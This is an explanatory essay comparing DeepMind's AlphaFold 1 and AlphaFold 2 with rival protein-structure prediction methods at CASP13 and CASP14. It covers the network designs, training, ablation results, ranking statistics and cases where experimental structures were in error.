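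AlphaFold first fits a statistical model to the alignment, much as the expert teams' coupling programs did. For every pair of positions, the model contains a table of 22 by 22 numbers, one for each combination of amino acids or other symbols, such as a gap. The standard program CCMpred reduces each table to a single number, the strength of the coupling. AlphaFold's neural network receives both that number and all 484 table entries, so it can also use information about which amino acids change together.

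This is a residual network, like the one Xu's group used for contacts. It has 220 blocks of layers and treats the grid of residue pairs as an image. It works on 64-by-64-pixel squares, each covering the pairs between two stretches of 64 residues, and averages many overlapping squares into a map of the whole protein. DeepMind trained it on 29,427 domains from the Protein Data Bank. Because the squares could start anywhere, one protein provided thousands of different training examples.

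For each pair of residues, the network predicts a histogram of distances, with a probability for each of 64 bins, about 0.3 Å wide, between 2 and 22 Å. A contact predictor might give a pair a 5 per cent chance of being within 8 Å, which leaves open whether the residues are 9 or 20 Å apart. A histogram with a peak at 12 Å helps to position them even though they don't touch. Senior and colleagues found that narrow histograms had smaller errors than broad ones, so the width also indicates how reliable a prediction is.

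AlphaFold then converts the histograms into a potential, a function that gives a lower score to a more probable shape. A pair of residues at distance d contributes

−ln [ P(d) / R(d) ],

where P(d) is the predicted probability of that distance and R(d) is its probability in a reference distribution. A smaller network, which DeepMind trained without sequences or alignments, supplies R. Suppose a trial structure places two residues 6 Å apart, where P is 0.30 and R is 0.05. The pair contributes −ln 6, or about −1.8. If the structure places them 15 Å apart, where P is 0.01 and R is 0.04, the pair contributes about +1.4. Dividing by R prevents a distance from scoring well merely because it is common in all proteins.

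The full potential sums these contributions over all pairs and adds a term for the predicted backbone angles and a term from Rosetta that penalises overlapping atoms. Unlike Rosetta's own energy function, which is the same for every protein, this potential applies only to the protein whose alignment produced it.

The last stage finds a shape with a low potential. Two angles per residue determine the shape of the backbone, so a protein of 150 residues has 300 of them. Gradient descent calculates how the potential would change if each angle turned slightly, turns all 300 at once in the directions that lower it, and repeats this for hundreds of steps, whereas Rosetta makes random moves. Gradient descent can get stuck at the first low point it reaches, so DeepMind ran it 5,000 times for each protein. Most runs started from one of the 20 best structures so far, with random changes to its angles.

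A weakness of this design is that the predicted distances may contradict each other. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be 15 Å apart, but nothing in the network rules out such a prediction. Marcu, Tăbîrcă and Tangney (2022), in *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, point out that the network can produce distance maps that no real protein could match. The folding stage then has to find the best compromise between the conflicting distances.

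DeepMind's early CASP13 submissions came from two versions of its system that assembled fragments, as Rosetta does, according to the method description by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, *De novo structure prediction with deep-learning based scoring*. A neural network generated the fragments, each nine residues long. From target T0975 onwards, a gradient descent version replaced one of the two and supplied the first-choice model. Senior and colleagues later ran gradient descent on the earlier targets as well. On average it was more accurate than a run of fragment assembly in every difficulty class, and it didn't require dividing the protein into domains first.

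Both approaches still needed Rosetta, software from the competing Baker laboratory, for the final step. Gradient descent produces only a backbone, so DeepMind used Rosetta to add the side chains and make small adjustments.

Senior and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, testing each version on 377 domains from outside the training set. Without the distance histograms, the average TM-score fell from about 0.64 to 0.27. Removing the angle term, the reference distribution or Rosetta's overlap penalty made little difference, and the final adjustments in Rosetta raised the score by only 0.007. These results do not support AlQuraishi's statement in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, written just after the contest, that the reference distribution evidently had a large effect. The histograms could also be much coarser, as accuracy began to fall only with fewer than six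 bins.

Evans and colleagues list only two exceptions to the automatic procedure. People divided the very long target T0999 into domains, and they ranked the final models by hand in a few cases.

### What came from academic laboratories

AlphaFold 1 combined several ideas that academic groups had already developed. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), a letter to the journal *Bioinformatics*, credits these groups with the coupling analysis and the use of deep networks to turn couplings into contact maps.

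Xu's group had also moved from contacts to distances. It published its method a few weeks before the CASP13 results, and AlQuraishi thought the two teams had reached the idea independently. But Xu's program used only the mean and variance of each histogram to calculate lower and upper limits for the distance. Suppose a histogram has equal peaks at 6 Å and 14 Å. The mean is 10 Å, which the histogram makes improbable, and limits one standard deviation either side would allow anything from 6 to 14 Å. AlphaFold's potential keeps both peaks, so the folding stage can use whichever fits the rest of the protein.

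Potentials made for a single protein were not new either. AlQuraishi cites academic examples from 2012 and 2018. *3 = 1 + 2*, a retrospective by the developers of the SPOT-Fold program, dates the combination of such a potential with fragment-free folding to nearly ten years before AlphaFold. SPOT-Fold used predicted angles and a contact map. Its developers have an interest in claiming credit, but the similarities they describe are real.

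AlQuraishi said that DeepMind added to earlier work by using the whole histogram as the potential, learning the reference distribution from data, and training a far deeper network than other groups had used for proteins. He also thought that its rivals together knew enough to build something that might have matched AlphaFold. Zhang's laboratory had a sophisticated folding program but gave it only contacts, while Xu's had distances but a simple way of folding. Neither knew what the other was doing, because laboratories tended to keep their methods secret until each round of CASP was over.

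### The lead on proteins without a good template

The size of AlphaFold's lead depends heavily on which domains and score we use. The table compares AlphaFold with Zhang's human group, its closest rival.

| Summed z-score | Domains | AlphaFold 1 | Zhang | Lead | Lead per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free modelling | 31 | 52.8 | 36.6 | 44% | 0.52 SD |
| Free modelling and borderline | 43 | 68.3 | 48.2 | 42% | 0.47 SD |
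| All classes, floor of −2 | 104 | 120.4 | 107.6 | 12% | 0.12 SD |
| All classes, floor of 0 | 104 | 128.1 | 108.2 | 18% | 0.19 SD |

MULTICOM came third over all classes, scoring 99.5 with the floor at −2. The last column is the easiest to interpret. If the scores on a typical domain had a standard deviation of 10 GDT_TS points, AlphaFold's lead would be about 5 points per domain in free modelling and just over 1 point over all classes.

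The rows are not exactly comparable. Senior and colleagues took the free-modelling figures from a ranking that uses the best of each group's five models and combines GDT_TS with QCS, a score for how well a model arranges the helices and strands. The figures for all classes use each group's first model and GDT_TS alone. The choice of score doesn't explain the lead, though. Abriata and Dal Peraro report in the free-modelling assessors' presentation, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, that the same groups came top whether they used GDT_TS, QCS or both.

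Two measures that don't use z-scores also show AlphaFold's lead on hard proteins. AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of the 43 domains, while the next best method did so on 14. The assessors also chose the best models for each domain by eye, and Senior and colleagues report that AlphaFold had nearly twice as many of these as any other group. They also tested whether the lead over Zhang's group could be chance by comparing the two groups' z-scores domain by domain. The p-value was 0.0032, which means that a lead at least this large would arise about three times in a thousand if the two groups were equally good.

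AlphaFold sometimes found the right fold with very little evolutionary evidence. The standard search found only 42 sequences related to one domain of T0990, a 552-residue protein. AlphaFold's first model for this domain had a GDT_TS of about 50, roughly the level at which the overall fold is right, and the assessors judged it the best.

AlphaFold did not always win, even on hard proteins. Abriata and Dal Peraro name six targets for which a group outside the top five had the best model outright. ZHOU-SPOT won clearly on T0998 and Jones-UCL on T1010, and the Baker laboratory had the best model of T0975. AlQuraishi cites T0998, which had few known relatives, as an example of a protein on which methods that depend on evolutionary evidence do poorly.

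On some other hard domains, the leading groups did almost equally well. The assessors found 12 on which many groups came close to atomic accuracy. One was a domain of 139 residues in T1001, a free-modelling target, where 106 models formed the cluster with the best fold. Each group could submit at most five models, so at least 22 groups found that fold. But on a domain of 115 residues in T0968s2, the best cluster had only 12 models, including AlphaFold's first. AlphaFold led because it did well on more hard proteins than any other group, though other groups also did well on many of those proteins.

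AlphaFold 1's models of hard proteins were also far from experimental quality. Senior, Evans and colleagues report an average GDT_TS of 61.4 in their earlier paper on the contest, *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (2019). Only 11 of the 43 domains reached 70, the level CASP's assessors later used for high quality. A biologist could often learn a new protein's general fold from AlphaFold 1 but could rarely rely on the details.

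### Proteins with templates

A separate team, Croll and colleagues, assessed the 61 domains with templates. Predictors could include an error estimate, in ångströms, for each part of a model, and the accuracy of these estimates made up a third of the assessors' score. Another third came from GDT_HA, the strict version of GDT_TS, and the rest from three measures of local detail. AlphaFold came fourth on this score, behind Zhang's human group, Seok-refine (which selected and refined other groups' server models) and Zhang-Server, in that order.

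Without the error estimates, AlphaFold came first, ahead of Zhang, MULTICOM and Seok-refine.

Croll and colleagues included the error estimates because they considered knowing how far to trust a prediction nearly as important as having a good one. They demonstrated the estimates' practical value with molecular replacement, in which crystallographers use a model of a protein to interpret X-ray data from its crystal. A badly placed loop in the model makes this harder, but with good error estimates the software can give the loop less weight.

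For one domain of T1002, the assessors measured how much each model improved the fit to the X-ray data. An improvement of 60 units is usually enough to solve a structure. A model from the Baker laboratory's server improved the fit by 989 when all its parts were weighted equally, slightly less than the best rival model's 1,053. When the parts were weighted by the model's error estimates, the improvement rose to 3,186. Over all the proteins in this test, AlphaFold's models were narrowly the most useful without error estimates, but the Baker server's were clearly better with them.

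However, AlphaFold's poor estimates resulted partly from a misunderstanding. CASP's instructions asked for error estimates in ångströms but didn't specify how to align the model with the experimental structure. Most template-based groups estimated the error within each domain, while DeepMind estimated it relative to the whole chain. If a model's two domains are each accurate to 1 Å but the angle between them is uncertain, the error relative to the whole chain could be 20 Å. Croll and colleagues called DeepMind's reading quite reasonable, though it made many of AlphaFold's estimates 10 to 100 times larger than they had expected. First place is therefore a better guide to the accuracy of AlphaFold's shapes than fourth place, which also reflects the unclear instructions.

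Senior and colleagues also report that, by the assessors' formula, AlphaFold ranked fourth on first models but first when each group was credited with the best of its five models. AlphaFold evidently did not always put its best model first.

The overall ranking also doesn't show how differently AlphaFold performed on the two classes of template-based target. AlphaFold was the top group on the 21 hard targets, which had only distant templates. On one domain each from T0981 and T0957s1, its first model scored 12 GDT_TS points higher than any other group's first model. On the 40 easy targets, methods that started from a template did better than AlphaFold.

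A close template, the known structure of a closely related protein, helped because its side chains were a better guide than Rosetta's calculation of which positions have low energy. Croll and colleagues scored how far each model's side chains deviated from the experimental structure, so lower scores are better. On T0965, a hard target, AlphaFold had the best score, 0.241 against an average of 0.367. On T0961, an easy one, its best model scored 0.217, only slightly better than the average of 0.247 and well behind the best group's 0.156.

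AlphaFold's models were also more physically plausible than those of some of its closest competitors. For the same domain of T0981, Zhang-Server's model ranked second by the standard scores, but 28 per cent of the links between its residues had twists or flips that real proteins almost never have. AlphaFold's model had few such faults.

### The objection that z-scores favoured AlphaFold

On CASP's online forum, a commenter congratulated DeepMind but argued that the z-score ranking was biased towards new methods. Good models made with traditional template-based methods tend to resemble one another, so they earn low z-scores.

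The commenter instead averaged GDT scores over 112 domains. Zhang's human group came first with 71.72, MULTICOM second with 70.98 and AlphaFold third with 70.53. Zhang-Server followed with 69.33. The commenter also wrote that AlphaFold had done badly compared with others on quite a few targets.

Easy targets on which every group does equally well can shrink AlphaFold's lead in the average, but they can't reverse it. Suppose AlphaFold led Zhang's group by 5 points on each of 43 hard domains and tied on the other 69. Its average would still be 1.9 points higher. To finish 1.19 points ahead, as it did, Zhang's group would have had to lead by about 5 points on each of those 69 domains. Whatever the exact figures, Zhang's group must have been more accurate than AlphaFold on a substantial number of proteins, or much more accurate on a few.

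When CASP counts negative z-scores as zero, AlphaFold's total rises by 7.6, while Zhang's rises by only 0.6 and MULTICOM's by 0.5. The two expert teams therefore almost never did worse than the average entrant, while AlphaFold sometimes did, by enough to lose a noticeable part of its lead when negative scores count.

This also explains why AlphaFold came first in the template-based assessment without error estimates but third in average GDT. That assessment set the minimum score for a model at 0, so AlphaFold's below-average models did not count against it, whereas every bad model lowers a plain average.

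The objection does much less to explain the lead on hard proteins. The count of 24 domains against 14 depends only on how closely each model matches the experiment, so an unusual method gets no bonus. The same is true of the assessors' choice of best models by eye. AlphaFold was better at predicting proteins without good templates, and z-scores gave those successes more weight in the overall ranking than a plain average would.

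In 2018, a biologist would therefore have done at least as well with Zhang's models as with AlphaFold's for a protein with a close relative of known structure. AlphaFold was the better choice when the protein had only distant relatives of known structure or none, though another group would still have had the best model in some cases.

### How far the result ran ahead of the trend

AlQuraishi, who had taken part in CASP13 with his own method, measured progress by the average GDT_TS of the top two groups in free modelling at each round. After about ten years of almost no progress, scores had risen between CASP10 in 2012 and CASP12 in 2016. He used the average gain per round over that period as the expected gain for CASP13. The second-best group improved by almost exactly that amount. AlphaFold improved on the best score of 2016 by about 1.8 times as much, which he described as roughly two CASPs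 in one.

He warned readers not to put much weight on this figure, because the trend rested on only two intervals between rounds. Progress in the first was slight, while the gain in the second, from CASP11 to CASP12, was about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold's. AlphaFold's gain was therefore about twice the recent average. The CASP12 gain had attracted almost no press coverage, and AlQuraishi attributed some of the difference in coverage to DeepMind's publicity.

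Much of the progress in 2018 was common to the field, according to the organisers' figures. For each round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues plotted the GDT_TS of the best models against the difficulty of the target. In earlier rounds the line fell steeply for the hardest proteins, but in 2018 it stayed above 60. When they averaged the six best groups on each target, they saw a similar but less marked improvement. The free-modelling targets were about as difficult as those of 2016, so easier proteins don't explain the improvement. They found no visible improvement on the easiest template-based targets.

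Contact prediction had improved too. The best group's most confident contacts were 47 per cent correct in 2016 and 70 per cent in 2018, and several groups did about equally well. The organisers credited deep networks for the gain, and singled out DeepMind for also predicting distances successfully.

AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas, such as using the full distance histogram, and half from the engineering of the network. He expected academic groups to catch up on much of it fairly soon. But he was severe about their defeat by a small team of newcomers, which he blamed on secrecy between rounds and a shortage of professional software engineers in university laboratories. He criticized drug companies more harshly, because in his view they had neglected a problem central to their business.

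He did not think AlphaFold had solved structure prediction. He estimated that the best methods could predict the overall fold very well for perhaps 30 per cent of proteins and reasonably well for another 20 per cent. Designing a drug requires an accuracy of about 1 Å in the pocket where it binds, and he was unsure whether CASP13 had brought any detectable progress toward that accuracy.

He calculated that if the trend continued with AlphaFold included, the average GDT_TS in free modelling might reach about 85 by 2022, two rounds later. He would consider overall fold prediction solved at that level, but saw no particular reason to expect the trend to last. DeepMind's introduction of its engineering skills to the field was a one-time event, and he suspected that many people had left the CASP13 meeting too optimistic.

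## CASP14 in 2020: a wide lead on almost every protein

AlphaFold 2 averaged a GDT_TS of 84.6 on the 38 most difficult domains of CASP14, according to Kinch and colleagues. That was about the level AlQuraishi had projected for 2022. AlphaFold 2 also led on proteins with close templates, where AlphaFold 1 had lost to the best expert teams. Its summed z-score over all classes was 244.0, while the runner-up, a human group from the Baker laboratory, scored 90.8.

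### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 1's neural network predicted distances between residues, and a separate step then searched for a shape that fit them. AlphaFold 2 uses a single network to get from the alignment to the coordinates of the atoms. Jumper and colleagues describe its two main parts. The Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, computes how the residues relate to each other, and the structure module builds the three-dimensional model.

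The network receives the target's sequence, a multiple sequence alignment and a few templates if any exist. It keeps its working information in two tables:

- The MSA representation has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue, like the alignment itself. Each cell holds a list of numbers that describe one residue in one sequence.
- The pair representation has a row and a column for each residue. Each cell holds a list of numbers about the relation between two residues, such as how far apart they are likely to be.

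Every Evoformer block updates both tables and passes information between them in both directions.

To update the entry for residues 20 and 95 in the pair table, the block multiplies the two residues' numbers within each sequence and adds up the products over all sequences. Suppose one of these numbers is +1 for a large amino acid and −1 for a small one. If four sequences have +1, +1, −1, −1 at position 20 and −1, −1, +1, +1 at position 95, the sum is −4, which shows that a large residue at one position goes with a small one at the other. If position 95 has +1, −1, +1, −1 instead, the products cancel to 0. The real network has many numbers per cell, and training determines what they represent. Earlier systems extracted this kind of information once, before or at the start of the calculation, whereas AlphaFold 2 extracts it again in every block.

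Information flows from the pair table back to the MSA representation through attention, an operation in which a network calculates how much weight each item should give to every other item and combines their information accordingly. AlphaFold 2 applies attention along each sequence and uses the pair table to adjust the weights. For example, if the table indicates that residues 20 and 95 are close, the network can pass more information between them. This can improve the MSA representation, which then provides better information about pairs in the next block.

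The pair table could still contain contradictory distances like those that weakened AlphaFold 1. AlphaFold 2 reduces them with triangle updates, which revise the entry for each pair using every possible third residue. In simplified form, one of these updates is

new(i, j) = old(i, j) + Σₖ a(i, k) × b(j, k),

where a and b are numbers that the network calculates from the pair table, and the sum runs over all residues k. If i and j are both close to k, the term for k can shift the entry for i and j towards a short distance. Another update uses attention. It revises the pair (i, j) from the pairs (i, k), with weights that depend partly on (j, k), the remaining side of the triangle. Neither update forces the distances to be consistent, but both make it easy for the network to learn consistency during training.

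The structure module treats the backbone of each residue as a rigid triangle of three atoms that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. In each round, the module updates its description of every residue and uses it to calculate a shift and a rotation for each triangle.

The module updates the descriptions with a geometric form of attention. It attaches several points to each residue, and residues whose points lie close together in space tend to exchange more information. Only the distances between points matter, so the result doesn't depend on which way the whole protein faces, and the network doesn't need to learn separately what a helix looks like from every direction.

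The module can break the bonds that join the residues into a chain while it moves the triangles. This lets AlphaFold 2 move a misplaced strand without moving the rest of the protein. In Rosetta's search, a bend at one residue swings the rest of the chain, so fixing one region can spoil another. A penalty in the last phase of training discourages broken bonds, and a short physics-based adjustment after each prediction repairs any that remain. Small additional networks predict the side-chain angles.

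AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back into the same network, a process DeepMind calls recycling. To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks. Over four passes, this gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein. For T1024, a transport protein, the network found the right shape for both domains within the first few blocks. For T1064, a coronavirus protein of 106 residues, it rearranged the helices and strands many times, and it took nearly all of the blocks to reach a good structure.

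### How DeepMind trained it

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. AlphaFold 2's main loss is the frame-aligned point error. To calculate it, choose a residue k and lay the predicted structure over the true one so that the two triangles for k coincide. Then measure d(k, i), the distance between each predicted atom i and its true position. Do the same for every other residue. Apart from scaling, the loss is the average over all k and i of

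min( d(k, i), c ),

where c is a cap on the error. Suppose a model has two accurate domains but the wrong angle between them. When k is in one domain, the atoms of that domain have small errors, while many atoms in the other domain reach the cap. Without a cap, these large errors would dominate the average, and improvements within each domain would hardly affect it. The loss also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image. A comparison of distances between residues can't do this, because the distances are the same in both.

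During AlphaFold 2's training, errors in the final coordinates lead to changes in every part of the network, including the parts that process the alignment. AlphaFold 1's network was trained to predict distances, so its training didn't measure whether those distances would produce a good structure. AlphaFold 2 still predicts distance histograms, but only as an extra training task. In another, DeepMind hid or changed some of the letters in the alignment and trained the network to restore them. The network learns from this how positions vary together, without a fixed formula for correlation.

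DeepMind first trained the network on experimental structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by 30 April 2018. It then used a trained version of the network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on these and the experimental structures. Three quarters of the new network's training examples were predictions and one quarter were experimental structures.

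AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy. A score called lDDT measures how well the distances around each residue match those in the experimental structure, without laying one structure over the other. The network's prediction of this score is the pLDDT. On 10,795 protein chains released after the training data, Jumper and colleagues found the relation

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17.

A pLDDT of 90 corresponded to a true score of about 89 on average. The correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.76, so the estimate was useful but could be well off for a particular protein.

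DeepMind used pLDDT to choose which of its five models to submit first. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports an average GDT_TS of 87.32 for all five models, 88.01 for the first choice and 88.81 for the best of the five. It also reports that the choice achieved 86 per cent of the possible gain, but that figure comes from dividing the 0.69 points gained by the 0.80 points still missing. The full possible gain was 1.49 points, so pLDDT achieved 46 per cent of it. The choice hardly affected the result, because the five models were usually about equally good.

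### Which changes mattered

The Baker laboratory studied the new design closely after CASP14. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five advances:

1. The network receives the alignment itself rather than a summary of its correlations.
2. Attention replaces convolution, the image-processing method that AlphaFold 1 used on small squares of the distance map. Attention can connect residues that are far apart in the sequence in one step.
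3. Information passes back and forth between the alignment and the pairs.
4. The network refines the coordinates of atoms directly.
5. Training adjusts the whole network to improve the final structure.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), written in the week after the results, AlQuraishi pointed out that the usual statistics computed from an alignment describe only how two positions vary together, while the full alignment can reveal patterns among three or more. With the full alignment, the network can also learn to ignore sequences that a database search has included by mistake.

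To find out which components of the network mattered, Jumper and colleagues tested versions without some of them on 87 domains from CASP14 and 2,261 recent protein chains without close templates. Many components contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, whereas AlphaFold 1's had depended overwhelmingly on its distance histograms. Recycling improved accuracy markedly and added little training time. Training on the network's own predictions also helped considerably, although the network was already highly accurate when trained only on experimental structures. Either kind of triangle update was enough to produce accurate structures, but using both was better.

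Other parts added almost nothing to accuracy. In CASP14, DeepMind ran the Evoformer several times per protein with different random selections of sequences from the alignment, but later found that a single run was about as accurate. The final physics-based adjustment removed unrealistic bonds and overlaps but did not raise GDT_TS.

AlphaFold's accuracy also depended on its sequence data. Two of the databases DeepMind used, BFD and MGnify, included many sequences from soil, seawater and other environmental samples. Removing BFD lowered the average GDT_TS on the CASP14 proteins by 0.4 points, and removing MGnify lowered it by 0.7. Either database could largely make up for the loss of the other, but removing both lowered the average by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few changed by more than 20 points.

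This fits a threshold that Jumper and colleagues found in a larger sample. Accuracy fell substantially when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, but sequences beyond about 100 brought only small gains. They suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape, and relies on it much less to refine the details.

Kinch and colleagues note that the tFold groups from Tencent AI Lab, like AlphaFold 2, used attention at CASP14, and their best entry finished in the top ten. But tFold predicted contacts and distances rather than coordinates, and did not use the environmental sequences. Its result shows that attention alone was not enough to match AlphaFold 2, but it does not show which of the differences mattered most.

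### The size of the lead

CASP's ranking of first models covers 92 domains. AlphaFold 2 had a summed z-score of 244.0, compared with 90.8 for BAKER and 89.0 for BAKER-experimental, another human group from the same laboratory. These totals use a floor of −2.0, which DeepMind's paper on CASP14 misprints as 2.0. AlphaFold 2 led BAKER by an average of 1.67 standard deviations per domain. If the standard deviation on a typical domain was 10 points of GDT_TS, the lead would be almost 17 points.

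AlphaFold 2's total is exactly the same with a floor of 0, so its first model did not score below the field's average on any of the 92 domains. In 2018, below-average models lowered AlphaFold 1's total by 7.6 points.

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. Jumper and colleagues counted the best of its five models and found that 87 of the 92 domains scored above 70 and 58 scored above 90, a level close to experimental accuracy. AlQuraishi writes that he guessed a median of about 80 when he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved. In 2018, he had not expected most targets to exceed 90 until the late 2020s.

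On 87 domains, AlphaFold 2's median backbone RMSD at 95 per cent coverage was 0.96 Å (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16 Å), compared with 2.8 Å (2.7 to 4.0 Å) for the next best method. With side chains included, the medians were 1.5 and 3.5 Å. AlQuraishi gives AlphaFold 2 a higher median backbone RMSD of 1.6 Å, probably because his figure also includes the worst 5 per cent of residues.

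AlphaFold 2 was also highly accurate on proteins outside CASP. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 chains without close templates that the Protein Data Bank had released after the training data. The median error was 1.46 Å at 95 per cent coverage. They scored whole chains, so this figure includes errors in how domains fit together, which CASP's single-domain scores leave out.

Kinch and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2 on the 38 difficult domains with a composite of the best first model from any other group for each domain. The composite averaged 66.5, about 18 points below AlphaFold 2, so AlphaFold 2 led every other team by at least that much on average. AlphaFold 2 scored above 70 on 33 of the 38 domains and above 90 on 14.

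For the 23 free-modelling domains, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that about 30 per cent of the best models had a GDT_TS above 90 and 75 per cent scored at least 80. Nearly all of these models came from AlphaFold 2, and their median score must have been between 80 and 90. The runner-up, BAKER, was much less accurate. It predicted the correct topology for 74 per cent of the 38 difficult domains, but a model can have the correct topology with a GDT_TS of only about 50.

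Large proteins were no harder for AlphaFold 2 than small ones. In 2018, only a few small difficult targets had models with nearly atomic accuracy. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored above 70 on 14 of the 15 difficult domains longer than 150 residues.

AlphaFold 2 was also much better at placing side chains, which affect how a protein binds other molecules. Kinch and colleagues scored side-chain positions from 0 to 100 for seven difficult targets with high-quality experimental structures. AlphaFold 2 averaged 62.6, and the next best models averaged 29.8. The gap is partly due to AlphaFold 2's better backbones, since a side chain attached to a misplaced backbone is usually misplaced too.

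AlphaFold 2's lead in GDT_TS varied greatly from protein to protein. On T1064, the coronavirus protein, its first model scored 87.0 and the next best 42.9. On T1065s2, a borderline target with a distant template, it scored 98.5 and BAKER 96.2. Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020) also found, in *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*, that the lead grew with the target's difficulty. For about 40 per cent of the difficult domains, at least one other group came within 15 per cent of AlphaFold 2's score, but it was not the same group each time.

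Three counts show how rarely another group did better:

- AlQuraishi counted 88 of 97 targets on which AlphaFold 2 was best. In 2018, AlphaFold 1 had been best on about a third.
- Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group had a higher GDT_TS.
- Kinch and colleagues found two such cases among the 38 difficult domains.

The counts cover different sets of targets and may also differ in which of the five models they compare. In all of them, AlphaFold 2 ranked first on more than 90 per cent of the proteins.

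### Failures and experimental errors

AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five domains, all among the difficult targets. Two had experimental structures from NMR, and three belonged to complexes of several protein chains. In their CASP14 meeting presentation, *CASP14 Tertiary Structure Prediction Assessment Topology (FM) Category*, Kinch, Pei and colleagues likewise describe the remaining difficult targets as flexible proteins or chains that take their shape only as part of a complex.

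T1047s1 is an example of the latter. It belongs to a ring of dozens of chains in the flagellum, the rotating tail that bacteria use to swim. Part of each chain fits into the fold of its neighbour, so a single chain would have a different shape on its own. CASP had not told the predictors how the ring was assembled, and AlphaFold 2 modelled one chain at a time. It predicted the strands of a long sheet but placed the sheet at the wrong angle and curled it incorrectly. Its first model scored 50.5.

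When Kinch and colleagues compared the model with a version of the target in which the swapped part folded back onto its own chain, the score rose to 59.7. So the swap explains only some of the error. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that such a disagreement is not really a computational failure, because the predictors lacked the necessary information. But the model is still wrong for a biologist who wants to know the protein's shape in the flagellum.

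One of the two difficult domains on which AlphaFold 2 lost, T1047s2-D3, comes from the same complex. The other is T1029, where the loss was probably due to an error in the experimental structure. A server from the Kihara laboratory had the best first model for T1029, with a score of only 45.8, and AlphaFold 2 came third.

NMR does not produce an image of a protein. It provides measurements, including signals between atoms that are close together, and researchers calculate a structure to fit them. This makes it possible to check a prediction against the measurements as well as against the laboratory's structure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures Determined by NMR in CASP14*, did this for the round's three NMR structures:

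- **T1029:** AlphaFold 2's model fit the measurements better than the laboratory's structure did. After a new analysis of the data, the revised structure matched the model with a GDT_TS of 89.
- **T1055:** AlphaFold 2's model again fit the measurements better. The best prediction had already scored 90 against the laboratory's structure, so the disagreement was much smaller.
- **T1027:** The protein moves between different shapes. AlphaFold 2 may have predicted one of its less common ones, so there was no single correct structure to compare it with.

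The new analysis of T1029 used AlphaFold 2's model, so the score of 89 is not independent evidence. The better fit to the original measurements is more convincing.

Crystal structures can be misleading too. The assessor Daniel Rigden examined 105 residues, in small regions of seven targets, where the best models differed from the experiment. Of these, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may have pushed them out of their natural position. Kryshtafovych and colleagues add that the hardest targets tended to have the least precise experimental data. AlphaFold 2's slightly lower scores on hard proteins may therefore be partly due to experimental error.

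Some disagreements arise because a protein has more than one correct shape. T1024, which moves molecules across a membrane, alternates between a form that opens inwards and one that opens outwards. AlphaFold 2's first model opened inwards, but in the crystal a large molecule held the protein open outwards. DeepMind's third model, which it made by changing the inputs, matched the crystal structure more closely than any other group's model. Later measurements suggested that the first model had correctly predicted the inward-opening form.

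### The rivals had improved as well

BAKER was built on trRosetta, a system much like AlphaFold 1. Its neural network uses correlations in the alignment to predict the distance between each pair of residues and their relative orientation. Rosetta then builds a structure that fits these predictions. The orientations help because two residues 8 Å apart can have side chains that point towards each other or away. In 2020 the Baker laboratory also used a network that predicted where a model was likely to be wrong, so it could focus refinement there.

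Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021), in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, report that the second-best method in 2020 outperformed the best one from CASP13 in 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after accounting for target difficulty, and found that automatic servers had matched the best 2018 groups of any kind. DeepMind had published its 2018 method in detail but had not released all of its code.

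The field had improved since 2018. The Baker laboratory entered its 2018 version of Robetta again without changes, and Kinch and colleagues used it as a baseline. It finished 80th of 146 by summed z-score and averaged 0.47 standard deviations below the mean on the domains it modelled. The laboratory's updated server averaged 0.50 above the mean.

Other teams improved by similar means. *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how MULTICOM added a new network for predicting distances and used distances to judge finished models. FEIG-R2, which came fourth, refined models from Zhang-Server. Of the 23 starting models with the correct fold, it improved 21, by an average of 5 points of GDT_TS. Combining the two laboratories' tools helped, but the gain was small compared with AlphaFold 2's lead.

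The table compares AlphaFold's lead in the two rounds. All z-scores are for first models, with a floor of −2.

| | CASP13 (2018) | CASP14 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Domains in the ranking | 104 | 92 |
| AlphaFold's summed z-score | 120.4 | 244.0 |
| Runner-up's summed z-score | 107.6 (Zhang) | 90.8 (BAKER) |
| Lead over the runner-up | 12% | 169% |
| Lead per domain | 0.12 SD | 1.67 SD |
| Targets on which AlphaFold was best | about a third | 88 of 97 |

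AlphaFold's z-score lead per domain was about 14 times as large in 2020 as in 2018, even though its rivals' methods had improved. Z-scores depend on how all the teams scored, so AlphaFold's lead in accuracy did not necessarily grow by the same factor.

The lead had also spread to the easier proteins. In 2018, AlphaFold 1's lead per domain was about four times as large on the hardest proteins as over all classes. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 led by 1.49 standard deviations per domain on the 38 hardest domains, using the assessors' formula, and by 1.67 overall, using a slightly different one, so the small gap between these figures means little. The lead on easy targets is partly due to z-scores, which magnify small differences when most groups score alike.

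### What "solved" meant

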